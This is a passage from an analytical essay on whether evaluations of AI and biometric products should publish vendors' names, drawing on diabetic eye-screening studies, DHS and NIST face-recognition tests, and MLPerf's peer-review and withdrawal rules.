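| Retmarker, Retmarker | 83.7 | 18.2 | 24.6 |

To illustrate the columns, suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have referable disease, 200 have mild retinopathy that needs no referral and 700 have no visible retinopathy. With a sensitivity of 98.7 percent, NEC's product flags 99 of the 100 people with referable disease, while MONA flags 84. Among the 700 people with no visible retinopathy, NEC's product wrongly flags 430 and MONA 30.

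The mild cases explain why there are two columns of false positives. NEC's product flags about 193 of the 200 people with mild retinopathy, and MONA about 88. These people's eyes do show signs of disease, so flagging them is not exactly a mistake, but a human grader still has to look at the photographs. In all, the graders get 722 sets of photographs from NEC's product and 202 from MONA. The study's abstract gives only the narrower range, 4.3 to 61.4 percent, so a manager who planned staffing from it would hire too few graders.

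Whether this saving justifies MONA's 16 missed patients depends on how ill they are. About three quarters of the study's referable cases had mild retinopathy and signs of damage at the macula, the centre of the retina, and most of the missed patients came from this group. All eight products had a sensitivity of at least 96.7 percent for moderate-to-severe retinopathy and at least 95.8 percent for proliferative retinopathy. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the products did as well as or better than the graders who look at the photographs first. They propose using the software to decide which photographs need a human grader, so that a false alarm takes a few minutes of a grader's time and does not send a healthy person to hospital.

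Because the results name the vendors, anyone can also check each product against the NHS standard for human graders, which requires a sensitivity above 85 percent and a specificity above 80 percent (a false positive rate below 20 percent in the last column). Six of the eight products meet the sensitivity requirement, and only Remidio meets both. The specificity requirement is arguably too strict here, since the NHS set it to prevent unnecessary hospital visits. The ranking can also change with the settings, because six products, including NEC's, have a second approved threshold that produces fewer false positives but detects less disease.

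Names matter even more when results are broken down by patient group. MONA's sensitivity was 90.2 percent for people under 30 but 76.2 percent for people aged 75 and over, while NEC's product stayed above 97 percent in every age group. A clinic with many elderly patients can use these figures to choose a product. If the products had been called D and E, it could only have learned that some software does worse with older people.

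The English scores look far better than the American ones, but the two sets are not comparable. The VA counted any retinopathy as referable, including the mildest cases, whereas the English programme does not refer patients who have only mild retinopathy without damage at the macula. The cameras, patients and software versions also differed, so the improvement should not be credited to the decision to publish names.

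### Who was invited and who took part

Rudnicka and colleagues list all 25 vendors they invited and mark the eight that took part. The other 17 include Google, Airdoc and Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR.

In the methods paper, Fajtl and colleagues write that the team found 54 products, ruled out 32 because they had no CE mark (which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union) and invited 22 vendors in May 2022. The abstract gives the number as 25. The difference almost certainly comes from three more vendors that expressed interest between December 2022 and July 2023.

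All three latecomers took part, which raised the overall participation rate to 32 percent (eight of 25 vendors). Of the 22 vendors in the first round, only five took part, or 23 percent. The US team, which promised to hide vendors' names, got five of 23, or 22 percent, so the promise made no visible difference in these numbers.

In the first round, 18 of the 22 vendors had expressed interest by the end of June 2022. In July the team sent them details of what the software would have to do, including run offline, and by September only nine were still interested. Of the nine that dropped out, one said it could not run its product offline and the other eight did not reply to a reminder. Four more withdrew before the end of the year. All 13 left before any testing, so they count as refusals, although the researchers' flow chart lists the last four as withdrawals.

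Rudnicka and colleagues' *Supplementary appendix* (2025) gives three reasons for those four departures: the vendor could not deliver its software within six months, its algorithm did not produce results specific to diabetic retinopathy, or it was not confident its system would perform well on the English data.

The appendix is direct evidence that at least one vendor stayed out of a named comparison because it expected a poor score, which companies rarely admit, even anonymously. Some of the eight silent vendors may have had the same worry, but the appendix doesn't show whether they did. It also doesn't link reasons to particular vendors, so every first-round vendor that stayed away falls under some suspicion, including any whose only problem was a deadline.

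Comparing the invitation lists gives a little more evidence. Of the five companies in the masked US study, Eyenuk, OphtAI and Retmarker also took part in England, where their names would appear. Airdoc and Retina-AI Health were on the English list but did not take part. This would be expected if some vendors accept a test only when their scores are masked. But Remidio was on the US list, did not complete that study, and then took part in England under its own name. Google, SigTuple and RetinaLyze were on both lists but appeared in neither set of results. Vendors also have reasons for joining or declining that are unrelated to publicity, such as whether they want to sell to the NHS. The US team also let companies send a ready-made workstation, which is much easier than rebuilding a product to run on someone else's server.

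### The argument for publishing names

Cleland, Tufail and colleagues argue for named results in a comment that *The Lancet Digital Health* published alongside the English study. They compare the US paper to a cancer trial that shows one drug prolongs life but does not name it. They propose that researchers find all the approved products for a given use, invite every vendor, set the required performance in advance and admit only vendors that agree to have their results published under their own names. They also want researchers to publish the list of companies they invited.

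The comparison with a cancer drug is persuasive from the patient's point of view but weaker as a guide to running a study. Researchers can often obtain a drug without much help from its maker, but they could hardly have run eight companies' software on an offline NHS server without the companies' cooperation. However, if a study admits only willing vendors, any vendor can avoid being evaluated by refusing to take part.

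The comment acknowledges that the rule may introduce self-selection bias, because the vendors that agree may differ from those that don't. Rudnicka and colleagues write that other vendors may have declined for fear of poor results, and that the eight may have developed their products on similar populations. Both effects would make the published scores better than those of the market as a whole. The range of 83.7 to 98.7 percent covers only the eight products whose vendors agreed to take part, so a hospital considering one of the other 17 can't assume that its score would fall in that range.

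Publishing the invitation list partly solves the problem, because readers can see which companies were invited but did not take part. The comment's flow chart also recommends publishing each company's response. The English study counts the responses at each stage but does not match them to companies. Matching them would let readers distinguish a vendor that missed a deadline from one that expected to fail, though vendors might give less candid reasons if they knew these would appear beside their names.

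The comment also acknowledges that a vendor takes a commercial risk when it submits an approved product to another test. It argues that an independent result would make the vendor's claims more credible and might show it where to improve, which is probably true for a vendor with a strong product. The comment also proposes that health services recommend such studies when they decide what to buy. This matters more to a vendor with a weak product, which would gain little credibility from being tested. Screening programmes are large customers, and if a national programme bought only products with named results, a vendor that refused to take part would lose the contract.

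The comment's praise for the English study comes partly from people who ran it. Four of the comment's nine authors, Adnan Tufail, Catherine Egan, Alicja Rudnicka and Christopher Owen, also co-wrote the study, and a fifth, Alastair Denniston, sat on its advisory group. Readers can see the overlap by comparing the names, but the declaration of interests does not mention it, and the text describes the study as the work of "Rudnicka and colleagues". The overlap does not weaken the argument for naming vendors.

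Charles Cleland, the comment's first author, had made a similar argument two years earlier, in the review of studies from low-income and middle-income countries. Cleland, Rwiza and colleagues found 43 studies that had tested an AI tool for diabetic retinopathy on data entirely separate from its training data. Twelve of them, or 28 percent, named neither the tool nor its developer. Buyers cannot use those results, although some of the 12 studies may have tested university prototypes that had no brand name. Cleland and his colleagues found no study that directly compared two or more AI products, and they urged researchers who attempted such a comparison not to anonymise commercial systems.

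The other 31 studies named the product, but not all of them were independent. In 16, the authors declared conflicts of interest involving the product or its developer, and the developer had paid for nine of those 16. Buyers in these countries often had to choose between results that didn't name the product and results from people with a stake in it.

The English results have gone to NHS screening officials, who are still deciding whether the NHS should use such software. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme*, an external review of the evidence, is dated 25 March 2026.

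### What masking can offer

The best evidence for masking comes from Finland. For *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (2024), Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues approached 24 providers and promised to mask their identities. Twenty-one completed the study. Fourteen of these let the researchers list them as participants without linking them to their scores, and the other seven remain unknown.

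| | United States, 2021 | Finland, 2024 | England, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies or providers invited | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| Took part | 5 | 21 | 8 |
| Participants named | all | 14 of 21 | all |
| Scores linked to names | no | no | yes |
| People screened | 23,724 | 156 | 126,365 |
| Range of sensitivity (percent) | 51.0–85.9 | 13.3–96.7 | 83.7–98.7 |

The bottom row is strong evidence for masking. In the Finnish study, one participant's software caught only 13.3 percent of referable disease. That vendor seems very unlikely to have agreed to publication under its own name, and without the study, people outside the company might never have known that a product this poor was on offer. A regulator that wants to know how bad the worst software is, or whether its approval process catches it, can learn more from 21 masked results than from eight named ones.

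Thirona and iHealthScreen took part in the masked Finnish study, and the English list includes both among the vendors that did not participate.

Still, masking probably explains only part of the high turnout in Finland. The study was tiny by comparison, with 624 colour images for each algorithm to analyse, and it was open to products without a CE mark (only eight of the 21 had one). Taking part required very little work from a vendor. The US study offered the same protection but required much more work, and only five companies took part. The Finnish paper also lists an affiliation with Optomed, which made the camera and appears on the English list as a vendor of screening software. The Finnish team is therefore not clearly a neutral evaluator, and providers may have had business reasons to cooperate with it.

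A small sample is also a good reason to hesitate before naming vendors. With only 156 patients, a few unusual cases can noticeably change a product's score. Kubin and colleagues also say they knew little about the thresholds at which each product counted disease as referable, so a very low sensitivity could partly reflect a mismatch of definitions. A headline that a named company's product misses 87 percent of referable disease could ruin the company before anyone had checked the result. The English study had less reason to withhold names, because it had far more patients and had confirmed every installation with the vendor.

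As in the Vals studies, the English results were already old when published, and an old score does more harm to a named vendor. Fajtl and colleagues had finished running the software by August 2024, at least 16 months before the scores appeared in December 2025. Rudnicka and colleagues reduce the problem by giving version numbers for several products, such as EyeArt 3.0.0 and OphtAI 2.3, and the comment recommends repeat studies when new versions come out.

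## Face recognition: results published under aliases

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested face recognition products under aliases since 2018. Its results are masked, like those of the American and Finnish eye studies, but vendors that score well often announce which alias was theirs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, also tests face recognition, but publishes the results under the developers' names.

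### How the DHS rallies work

DHS holds its tests, called Biometric Technology Rallies, at the Maryland Test Facility. At the 2019 rally, FedScoop reported, 12 companies set up their systems in side-by-side lanes, and more than 400 paid volunteers queued to try them. DHS tests cameras together with matching software, which compares a new picture with stored ones. By 2022 it had tried more than 250 camera and software combinations, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*.

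Companies have to apply. For the 2019 rally, they sent DHS a white paper and a product video, according to SecureIDNews' *Biometric companies encouraged to submit for DHS Biometric Technology Rally*. A later call limited the paper to five pages and the video to two minutes, according to Biometric Update's *Deadline approaches for DHS tests of biometrics for groups and privacy technologies*.

In return, vendors get data that would be expensive to collect themselves. DHS pays for the rally, and one company told FedScoop that its next best option would be to commission a study. Biometric Update's *Hundreds of participants test high throughput systems for DHS biometrics rally* reports that RealNetworks planned to use its results to decide whether to keep investing in face recognition for live video. A vendor can therefore benefit from a rally even if no outsider learns its score.

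*Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020), which reuses images from the 2018 rally, calls the face recognition products "face1" to "face5". It attributes the aliases to information-sharing agreements between the organisers and the vendors.

DHS posts all the systems' scores under their aliases. A vendor that knows its own alias can see its rank but not which vendors ranked above it. It may still know some of the other entrants, because the 2019 rally included a demonstration day for visitors from government and industry, and reporters named RealNetworks and IDEMIA as participants.

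One vendor's announcement can also reveal another's result. Biometric Update's *Rank One facial recognition algorithm scores high accuracy* reports that Rank One's software identified everyone photographed by a system called Teton, which Tascent had recently revealed to be its own. Anyone who read both announcements knew how the two products performed together. Rank One's perfect score was probably not the only one, since Biometric Update's *DHS S&T Biometric Technology Rally results suggest face best for fast processing* reports that four matching systems had perfect scores on a single camera system.

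### The 2025 round

DHS has since moved on to testing products that check a person's identity remotely, for example when a customer opens a bank account by phone. Its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) had three tracks. The first tested whether software could match a selfie to the photo on an identity document, the second whether it could spot a forged document, and the third whether it could tell a live face from a fake such as a mask.

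The selfie track tested 16 vendors' systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. For each measure, DHS set a minimum standard, called a threshold, and a stricter one, called a goal. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met all the thresholds and five of those also met the goals.

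The two main measures were the false match rate, which is how often the software accepts an impostor, and the false non-match rate, which is how often it rejects the right person. The false non-match rate varied widely. Out of 1,000 honest applicants, Paravision's product would turn away fewer than one and Shufti's fewer than seven, going by the vendors' own accounts of their results. Three other vendors' products would each turn away more than 500.

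Those three products may be better than their results suggest. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the facility, said that high rejection rates might come from the configuration or from trouble processing the images. Taking the selfie caused no difficulty, but some products failed before comparing any faces because they could not extract the photo from the picture of the document.

The systems were more likely to accept impostors who resembled the document's owner. Software can easily tell a man of 60 from a woman of 20, but a fraudster with a choice of stolen documents will pick one that belongs to somebody similar. When DHS compared people with similar demographic traits, the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher, and only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates.

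The other two tracks went worse:

| Track | Systems | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie matching | 16 | Ten met all thresholds, five met the goals |
| Document checking | 7 | One met the target for stopping forgeries, and a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents |
| Live-face detection | 18 | Results varied widely; only one of the six "active" systems met all thresholds |

Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* concludes that none of the seven document checkers was robust.

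A similar DHS test in 2024 also had 16 entrants for selfie matching. Ten were viable and two others came close, according to Biometric Update's *HyperVerge only selfie biometrics provider to meet all RIVTD Track 2 benchmarks*. Ten of 16 also met the thresholds in 2025, but the aliases keep readers, including the companies' customers, from checking whether the same companies fell short twice.

### Vendors that name themselves

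Biometric Update's *Vendors reveal achievements in DHS biometrics rally* reports that companies started claiming their aliases about a week after the 2022 rally. The same happened with the 2025 selfie results. Shufti announced it was MTDS 15, Paravision announced it was MTDS 12, and Incode said it was one of the five vendors that met the goals. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first for matching a selfie to a document.

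These announcements are selective, even when they are accurate. Shufti reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of demographically similar people and called this "strong impostor resistance". That is 0.02 percent, twice the limit DHS had set as its goal for such comparisons. Paravision says it was the only vendor to meet all of DHS's goals, including this one. Paravision and IDEMIA can both claim to have led the field because they use different measures.

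In the live-face track, Identy.io's product let no attacks through, the best result of all 18 systems, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. But Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that it also mistook 6 percent of genuine users for fakes and so missed one of the thresholds. Readers need both figures to judge a product, because one that rejected everybody would also stop every attack.

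Incode and Microblink both claimed success in document checking, although no system was robust in that track. A buyer who sees a vendor described as a DHS "winner" should therefore look up the vendor's alias and read the rest of its scores.

### What silence tells a buyer

If vendors that did well announce their aliases, buyers may infer that the vendors that say nothing did badly. How justified that inference is depends mostly on whether the buyer knows that a silent vendor took part.

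Suppose that 60 companies sell selfie-matching software. Sixteen enter, five meet the goals, and four of those five announce it. The other 56 companies have announced nothing. Eleven of them entered and missed the goals, one entered and met them, and 44 never entered. If a buyer picks one of the 56 at random, the chance that it entered and missed the goals is about one in five. If the buyer learns that the company entered, the chance rises to 11 in 12.

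In 2019 outsiders could often tell which companies had taken part, because the companies stood in adjoining lanes and some spoke to reporters. This is harder with the remote tests. Biometric Update wrote that Paravision and IDEMIA had "revealed their participation" in the live-face track, which suggests that even the list of entrants was not public. If so, outsiders cannot tell a vendor that entered and stayed silent from one that never applied.

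Even if a buyer knows that a vendor took part, the vendor's silence doesn't show that its system failed. In the 2025 selfie track, five systems met every threshold but fell short of the goals, so their makers had respectable products but little to advertise. A vendor with a strong result may also stay silent or be slow to announce it. The announcements by Shufti, Paravision, Incode and IDEMIA account for at most four of the five systems that met the goals, so the maker of at least one has not yet announced its result.

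The inference is also weaker soon after the results come out, since a company's lawyers may take a month to approve a press release.

### NIST's named results

NIST tests face recognition software on its own computers, with images that the developers never see. Developers must sign NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test*, which rules out anonymous participation. The version for software that searches a collection of faces dates from January 2021. NIST has since renamed the programme and split it in two, but the procedures for taking part have not changed, according to *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page that the agency updated in April 2025.

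Under the agreement, a developer can withdraw without any public record until NIST receives its software. After that, NIST will test the software and publish all the results with the developer's name. Readers lose little information when a developer withdraws early, because it has no NIST score yet.

Developers also agree not to bring claims against the programme's staff or sponsors. This protects NIST from the kind of legal threat that could ruin a small evaluator.

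NIST accepts at most one new submission from each developer every four months. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) gives two reasons for the limit: to save computing time and to slow down developers who tune their software to the test. Tuning is possible even when the images are secret. A developer that submits ten slightly different versions learns from the scores which changes helped, and some of those changes will work better on NIST's images than on others. The limit slows this process to three versions a year.

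Software submitted for testing may not learn from the images or contact a server. If NIST catches it trying to connect, NIST will stop all tests for the organisation that submitted it, delete that organisation's reports and may disclose the violation. NIST also replaces its test material from time to time. It closed the programme until 8 September 2025 to update its computers and bring in new datasets, as Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported.

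Before the real test, NIST runs the same kind of consistency check as the English eye researchers did, but a developer whose software fails it may ask NIST to go ahead anyway. If one of the three poor performers in the DHS selfie track was badly configured, a check like this might have caught it.

A program can fail without a published score only by crashing or running too slowly, in which case NIST stops the test and asks for a new version. Grother and colleagues reserve the right to report that a slow program was unable to finish, but they do not promise to do so. This gap in reporting is fairly small, because software that runs properly but recognises faces badly still gets a published score.

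NIST's main results pages list each developer's two most recent programs, even if an older one was more accurate. This discourages best-of-N selection, because a developer's lucky score drops off the page once it submits two newer programs. Developers can still choose which results to advertise. Innovatrics published a chart of NIST results from July 2025 that compared "selected" vendors by their most accurate submissions. The chart included the statement NIST requires in such advertising, that the results are not an endorsement. Developers must also give the address of NIST's website, where buyers can find the vendors that the chart left out.

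### What the aliases buy, and who pays

NIST tests vendors by name and has no obvious shortage of participants, which weakens the case for aliases. Its March 2026 report on one-to-one matching included first entries from Iris ID and FPT Telecom and new software from half a dozen returning developers, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Developers also don't need an alias to try out unfinished software, since NIST accepts software that is not yet on sale.

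A NIST test requires less from a vendor than a DHS test. The developer sends a program, and NIST runs it on stored pictures. A DHS test covers much more of the product, including the phone, the document and the person holding them, so much more can go wrong in ways that embarrass the vendor. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) reports a separate test of five products under animal names. NIST had not yet tested the face recognition software used in two of them. This is weak evidence that aliases attract products that stay out of named tests, because the vendors may have had other reasons for not going to NIST.

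In 2016 NIST wanted help with a hard problem, face recognition on images of child exploitation, and let developers take part in a test anonymously. It told them that it wanted to help them improve their accuracy in any way possible. Names matter less in a test with that purpose, since a developer can learn from its mistakes without the public knowing who made them. DSIAC's *Pushing for Better Biometric Algorithms* (2018) similarly describes the first DHS rally as a way to help vendors improve.

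Aliases also seem to make it easier to publish failures. The document track is the best example, because the public now knows that all seven commercial products tested were unreliable, and a bank can plan for that whichever one it uses. Such openness might have been hard to get if the companies had expected to be named. But aliases did not guarantee full publication. Document checkers also struggled in an earlier DHS round, and DHS had not released the full results by the time it invited applications for the 2025 track, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T invites applications for ID document authenticity track of RIVR*.

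The aliases mainly disadvantage private buyers. DHS knows which company is behind each alias, and the centre that runs the tests advises federal agencies on what to buy. A bank, for example, can see that three of the 16 selfie products rejected more than half of honest customers, but not which three, so it may unknowingly buy one of them.

The bank can require vendors to disclose their aliases as a condition of bidding, then look up all their scores. Vendors evidently feel free to disclose aliases when their results are good. The bank should also ask which version DHS tested, because NIST's named results show that versions can differ greatly. In *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, Grother (2025) warns against using old algorithms and contrasts a false rejection rate of 28 percent with one below 0.2 percent for software delivered at different dates.

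More vendors will soon have to choose whether their results appear under an alias or their own name. In September 2026 DHS extended its remote tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The new round includes another attempt at document checking, and applications open in stages, according to a DHS notice carried by Newsroom America.

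## MLPerf: competitors check one another's results before publication

DHS and NIST test face recognition software themselves. In MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI computing systems, vendors test their own machines and submit the results. Their competitors then have almost three weeks to look for mistakes before publication.

The non-profit MLCommons organises MLPerf. Its more than 125 member organisations include the chip makers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. MLCommons (2026) counts more than 90,000 MLPerf results so far and says that government, industry and universities use them in buying decisions.

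### What the tests measure

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set standard. In one test, described in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the system trains the language model BERT on Wikipedia text until the model can fill in hidden words with 72 percent accuracy. MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs an already trained model.

Training times vary from run to run, so vendors repeat each test, drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. MLCommons estimates that the averages still vary by very roughly 2.5 percent for image tasks and 5 percent for the others, so a 3 percent lead on a language task could be due to chance.

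A vendor can also get a faster time by using more chips. Wccftech reports that in the June 2026 training round, the cloud company CoreWeave finished a test based on the language model DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes with 8,192 NVIDIA chips. A system with 256 of the same chips took 27.6 minutes, so the larger system was nearly 14 times as fast with 32 times as many chips. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares two results to point out a difference in the number of chips.

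### Same model or any model

In MLPerf's closed division, every vendor must use the same model and reach the same quality target. Vendors may rewrite the code to suit their hardware, because chips such as Google's and NVIDIA's need different software. In the open division, a vendor may change the model or retrain it.

The open division makes the closed division's rules easier to enforce. If a vendor departs from those rules in a clever way, reviewers can ask for the entry to move to the open division instead of accepting or rejecting it. The vendor still gets a published score, and the closed results remain comparable.

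A vendor can enter a result in the open division without needing the extra freedom. In 2025 AMD entered inference results there that it says met all the closed division's requirements. That may be true, but a buyer reading the open table has only AMD's word for it.

Training speed also depends on hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training starts, so a good chip can lose because of badly chosen settings. MLPerf partly corrects for this in its training rounds by letting vendors use one another's hyperparameters during the review, provided they declare it.

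### From registration to publication

The timetable below comes from MLCommons' submission rules, in a version from May 2024. Times are US Pacific.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least eight weeks before the deadline | The vendor registers and starts attending meetings |
| Thursday, the day before the deadline | Last chance to tell the chair that it will not enter |
| Friday, 1:00 pm | Deadline for results and code |
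| Friday, 1:30 pm | All vendors in the round receive a summary of the results |
| Week 1 | Vendors read one another's code; objections and audit results are due on Friday |
| Week 2 | Vendors answer objections, and the review committee starts to rule on them |
| Week 3, Wednesday, 1:00 pm | Final code and results are due; last chance to withdraw some or all results |
| Week 4, Wednesday, 10:00 am | MLCommons publishes all results at once, with the vendors' names |

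The vendors know the test material in advance, so they are blind only to their rivals' scores, and only until the deadline. They upload their results as encrypted files to keep the scores hidden until then. The rules allow an hour's grace after the deadline, which MLCommons wants to advertise "as little as possible", but the summary of results goes out after half an hour, so a late vendor could in theory see its rivals' scores before submitting its own.

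Every vendor must review at least one other. MLCommons ranks the vendors by how many results they entered and pairs neighbours on the list, so those with the most results tend to check each other. Two vendors that review each other have a reason to be thorough, but they could also go easy on each other. That risk is limited because every other vendor in the round can read the same code and object to it.

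Inference entries can also be audited. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) lists the steps but lets the auditor examine anything else that looks suspicious or interesting.

### What happens to an objection

MLCommons keeps the committee's deliberations, votes and specific decisions confidential, so outsiders don't normally learn about objections that the vendors settled before publication. However, the rules are detailed enough to show how a hypothetical objection would be handled.

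Suppose a vendor's code feeds the training data to the model in an order that the closed division does not allow. A rival files an objection that cites the lines of code and the rule they break. The two companies are supposed to talk first, and the vendor can admit the mistake and fix it. If the vendor disagrees, the review committee tries to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus". If that fails, the vendors vote.

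If the error changes performance by less than 2 percent and does not affect the ranking, the committee may allow it, provided the vendor corrects it next time. Otherwise the vendor must submit corrected code. If the rival is still unhappy, the committee decides at its last meeting whether to accept the correction or ask that the entry be moved to the open division or withdrawn.

Each company has one vote and may use it on its own entry. MLCommons defends this as a practical "balance of interests", because everybody on the committee is somebody's competitor. If the votes are tied, the committee's non-competing members decide, with a random number generator as a last resort.

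Any MLCommons member can still challenge a result after publication. The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter at this stage, and the investigator must have none. Challenges also appear to be limited to errors whose correction would cut performance by more than 5 percent, so a 3 percent error that would need fixing if found during the review might stand if found after publication. MLCommons keeps a public log of published results that it has since changed or invalidated.

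### Who knows about a withdrawal

A vendor that wants to withdraw has had 19 days to study its own and its competitors' scores, so it knows where it would rank. It can remove a single result and keep the rest, much as vendors could withdraw from single tasks in the Vals study of legal AI.

The rules don't require a vendor's withdrawal to be disclosed. Buyers see a blank where the result would have been, and they see the same blank if the vendor never entered that test or if the committee made it withdraw. The vendor's competitors have all seen the score, but the vendor has some protection because they can't use it in their advertising.

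The guidelines are less clear about what the vendor itself may say about a withdrawn result. No participant may publish results from a round before the official date. After that, the guidelines allow companies to publish results that MLCommons has not verified, as long as they label them "unverified". This probably covers withdrawn results, although the guidelines define the category mainly for results that a company never submitted. Few vendors are likely to want to advertise a score they have just withdrawn.

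MLCommons enforces these rules through its trademark. A company that breaks them has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons may also issue a public statement about the violation, bar the company from future rounds or, if it persists, permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

A vendor may enter hardware that is not yet on sale as a "preview", but it must submit the finished product in a later round and do at least as well. If it doesn't, MLCommons publicly marks the preview result as invalid. This discourages vendors from trying to win a round with a prototype they can't deliver.

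### Who entered the recent rounds

MLCommons lists 24 organisations in the v6.0 training round of June 2026. AMD, Google and NVIDIA are on the list, but Intel, Amazon and Huawei, which also make AI chips, are not. What The Chip Happened, a site for investors, counts 227 results.

Some companies that entered skipped some of the tests. Wccftech reports that no competitor of NVIDIA submitted a result for the DeepSeek-V3 test. AMD called its entry its most comprehensive yet in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), where each vendor has about 300 words to explain its results. Both statements can be true, since a company can enter more tests than ever and still skip one.

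The next training round, v6.1, came out on 16 November 2026. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, Koparkar (2026) reports that only NVIDIA's chips had results on every test. Koparkar names 19 partners that entered with NVIDIA's technology, including Google Cloud, which is also a competitor. Google (2026) published ten results in that round, some on its own chips and some on NVIDIA's.

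This double role makes it harder to tell who is absent. After the inference round of April 2026, taekim's newsletter post *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* described Google as absent, but NVIDIA listed Google Cloud among 14 partners that had taken part. Google probably entered systems with NVIDIA's chips but not its own.

NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all entered that April round and claimed top places. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) describes their results as only partly comparable, because the companies used different models, scenarios and system configurations. David Kanter, who runs MLPerf, called the round's 24 organisations a record in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026). That can't be a record for inference if insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) correctly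 reports 27 organisations in the round seven months earlier.

### Should the companies under test write the test?

The companies that compete in MLPerf also belong to the working groups that choose its tests and write its rules. AMD says it has helped define the workloads and rules of MLPerf Endpoints, a new inference benchmark, "since day 1", and it was one of the first five companies to submit results. MLCommons' submission rules refer vendors to a folder named "nvidia" for documentation of the inference compliance tests, which suggests that NVIDIA had a large part in writing those tests.

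MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* answers that the working group aims for a "critical balance of perspectives" by including members with experience of many kinds of AI hardware and software. MLCommons also has an advisory board approve proposed tests and tries to get opinions from people who won't be competing. However, some working groups may skip the board and rely on their own consensus.

The answer is fairly convincing when a rule would help one company at the expense of another, because rivals have the expertise to spot such a rule and a strong reason to object. They have much less reason to object to a test that makes all their products look good, or to propose one that would make them all look bad. Buyers, who have no vote, would care most about those cases.

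Another weakness of the voting rules is that they depend on voters having opposed interests. What The Chip Happened reports that almost all of the 24 organisations in the June round sell systems based on NVIDIA's chips. MLCommons stops a parent company and its subsidiary from both voting, but it doesn't restrict a chip maker's customers. If NVIDIA's customers sided with it, they could easily outvote AMD and Google, and with two thirds of the votes they could set the rules aside or exclude an entry. There is no sign that this has happened, and a company that buys from NVIDIA may well want a strong competitor to keep prices down. But outsiders can't check how anyone voted, because the votes are confidential.

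### Choosing which tests to enter

Peer review can catch a false result, but it can't prevent a chip maker from leaving out a test. A company can skip one because it expects to lose or because it lacks the engineers to adapt its software in time. A shortage of engineers alone might force a small company to skip most of the suite.

Selective entry has the most effect when someone adds up the results. NVIDIA counts 291 MLPerf wins since 2018, nine times as many as all other submitters combined. Its chips are very fast, but that total also reflects how many tests it enters and how often no one else enters them. MLCommons limits this effect by not publishing an overall score. Companies may calculate their own, but they can't present it as an official MLPerf result. Vendors therefore have no official average that a missing test could raise, whereas Corvo's withdrawal raised the average in the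 invented lease study.

MLCommons leaves buyers to put pressure on vendors that don't take part. In its *Benchmark Suite Results* for Endpoints, it says one aim of the benchmark is to let buyers ask for scores when they invite bids. A hospital group or government department with a large budget could insist on a result for the model it plans to use, but a start-up renting a few machines probably couldn't.

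The test software is public, so an outsider such as a university could run some of the tests that vendors skip. But only MLCommons members and approved test partners can submit results for review. Everyone else must wait until two weeks after the official results to publish and must label their results "unverified". By then, the vendors have already publicized their own.

### Results published before the review

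Endpoints also lets vendors submit at any time. MLPerf has traditionally published each benchmark's results about twice a year, which is slow for a market where important new models appear every few weeks. MLCommons promised in March 2026 that peer review and audits would "remain fully intact".

However, results now sometimes appear before the review. In November, NVIDIA announced that its new Vera Rubin system handled more than ten times as much work per watt as its predecessor, the GB300, when running the AI model Kimi K3. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result, but the Vera Rubin result was provisional and could still change in peer review. Koparkar discloses this further down in the post, but the opening paragraphs give the tenfold gain without mentioning that it is provisional.

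The figures in the post's small print support the claim. Vera Rubin produced 41,414 tokens (pieces of text) per second on 100.89 kilowatts, or about 410 per kilowatt. The GB300 produced 2,210 on 60 kilowatts, or about 37 per kilowatt, a ratio of roughly 11 to 1. But each user got 50.4 tokens per second from Vera Rubin and 56.2 from the GB300, so the post's description of the two systems as having "the same response speed" is only approximately true. A competitor reviewing the result might well raise this, because if NVIDIA had slowed the GB300 to match, the GB300 could probably have served more users at once, and the ratio would have been somewhat smaller.

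Endpoints makes it harder to publish only flattering measurements. MLCommons' submission software lets a vendor withdraw an entry or remove individual runs from it, but an entry that stays in must still include at least seven measurements, covering the whole range from quick replies for a few users to heavy traffic.

Early publication also helps readers notice withdrawals. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin result is already public, so people would notice if the company withdrew it during the review, whereas in an ordinary MLPerf round only its competitors would know.

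## Chatbot Arena: blind votes and withdrawn scores

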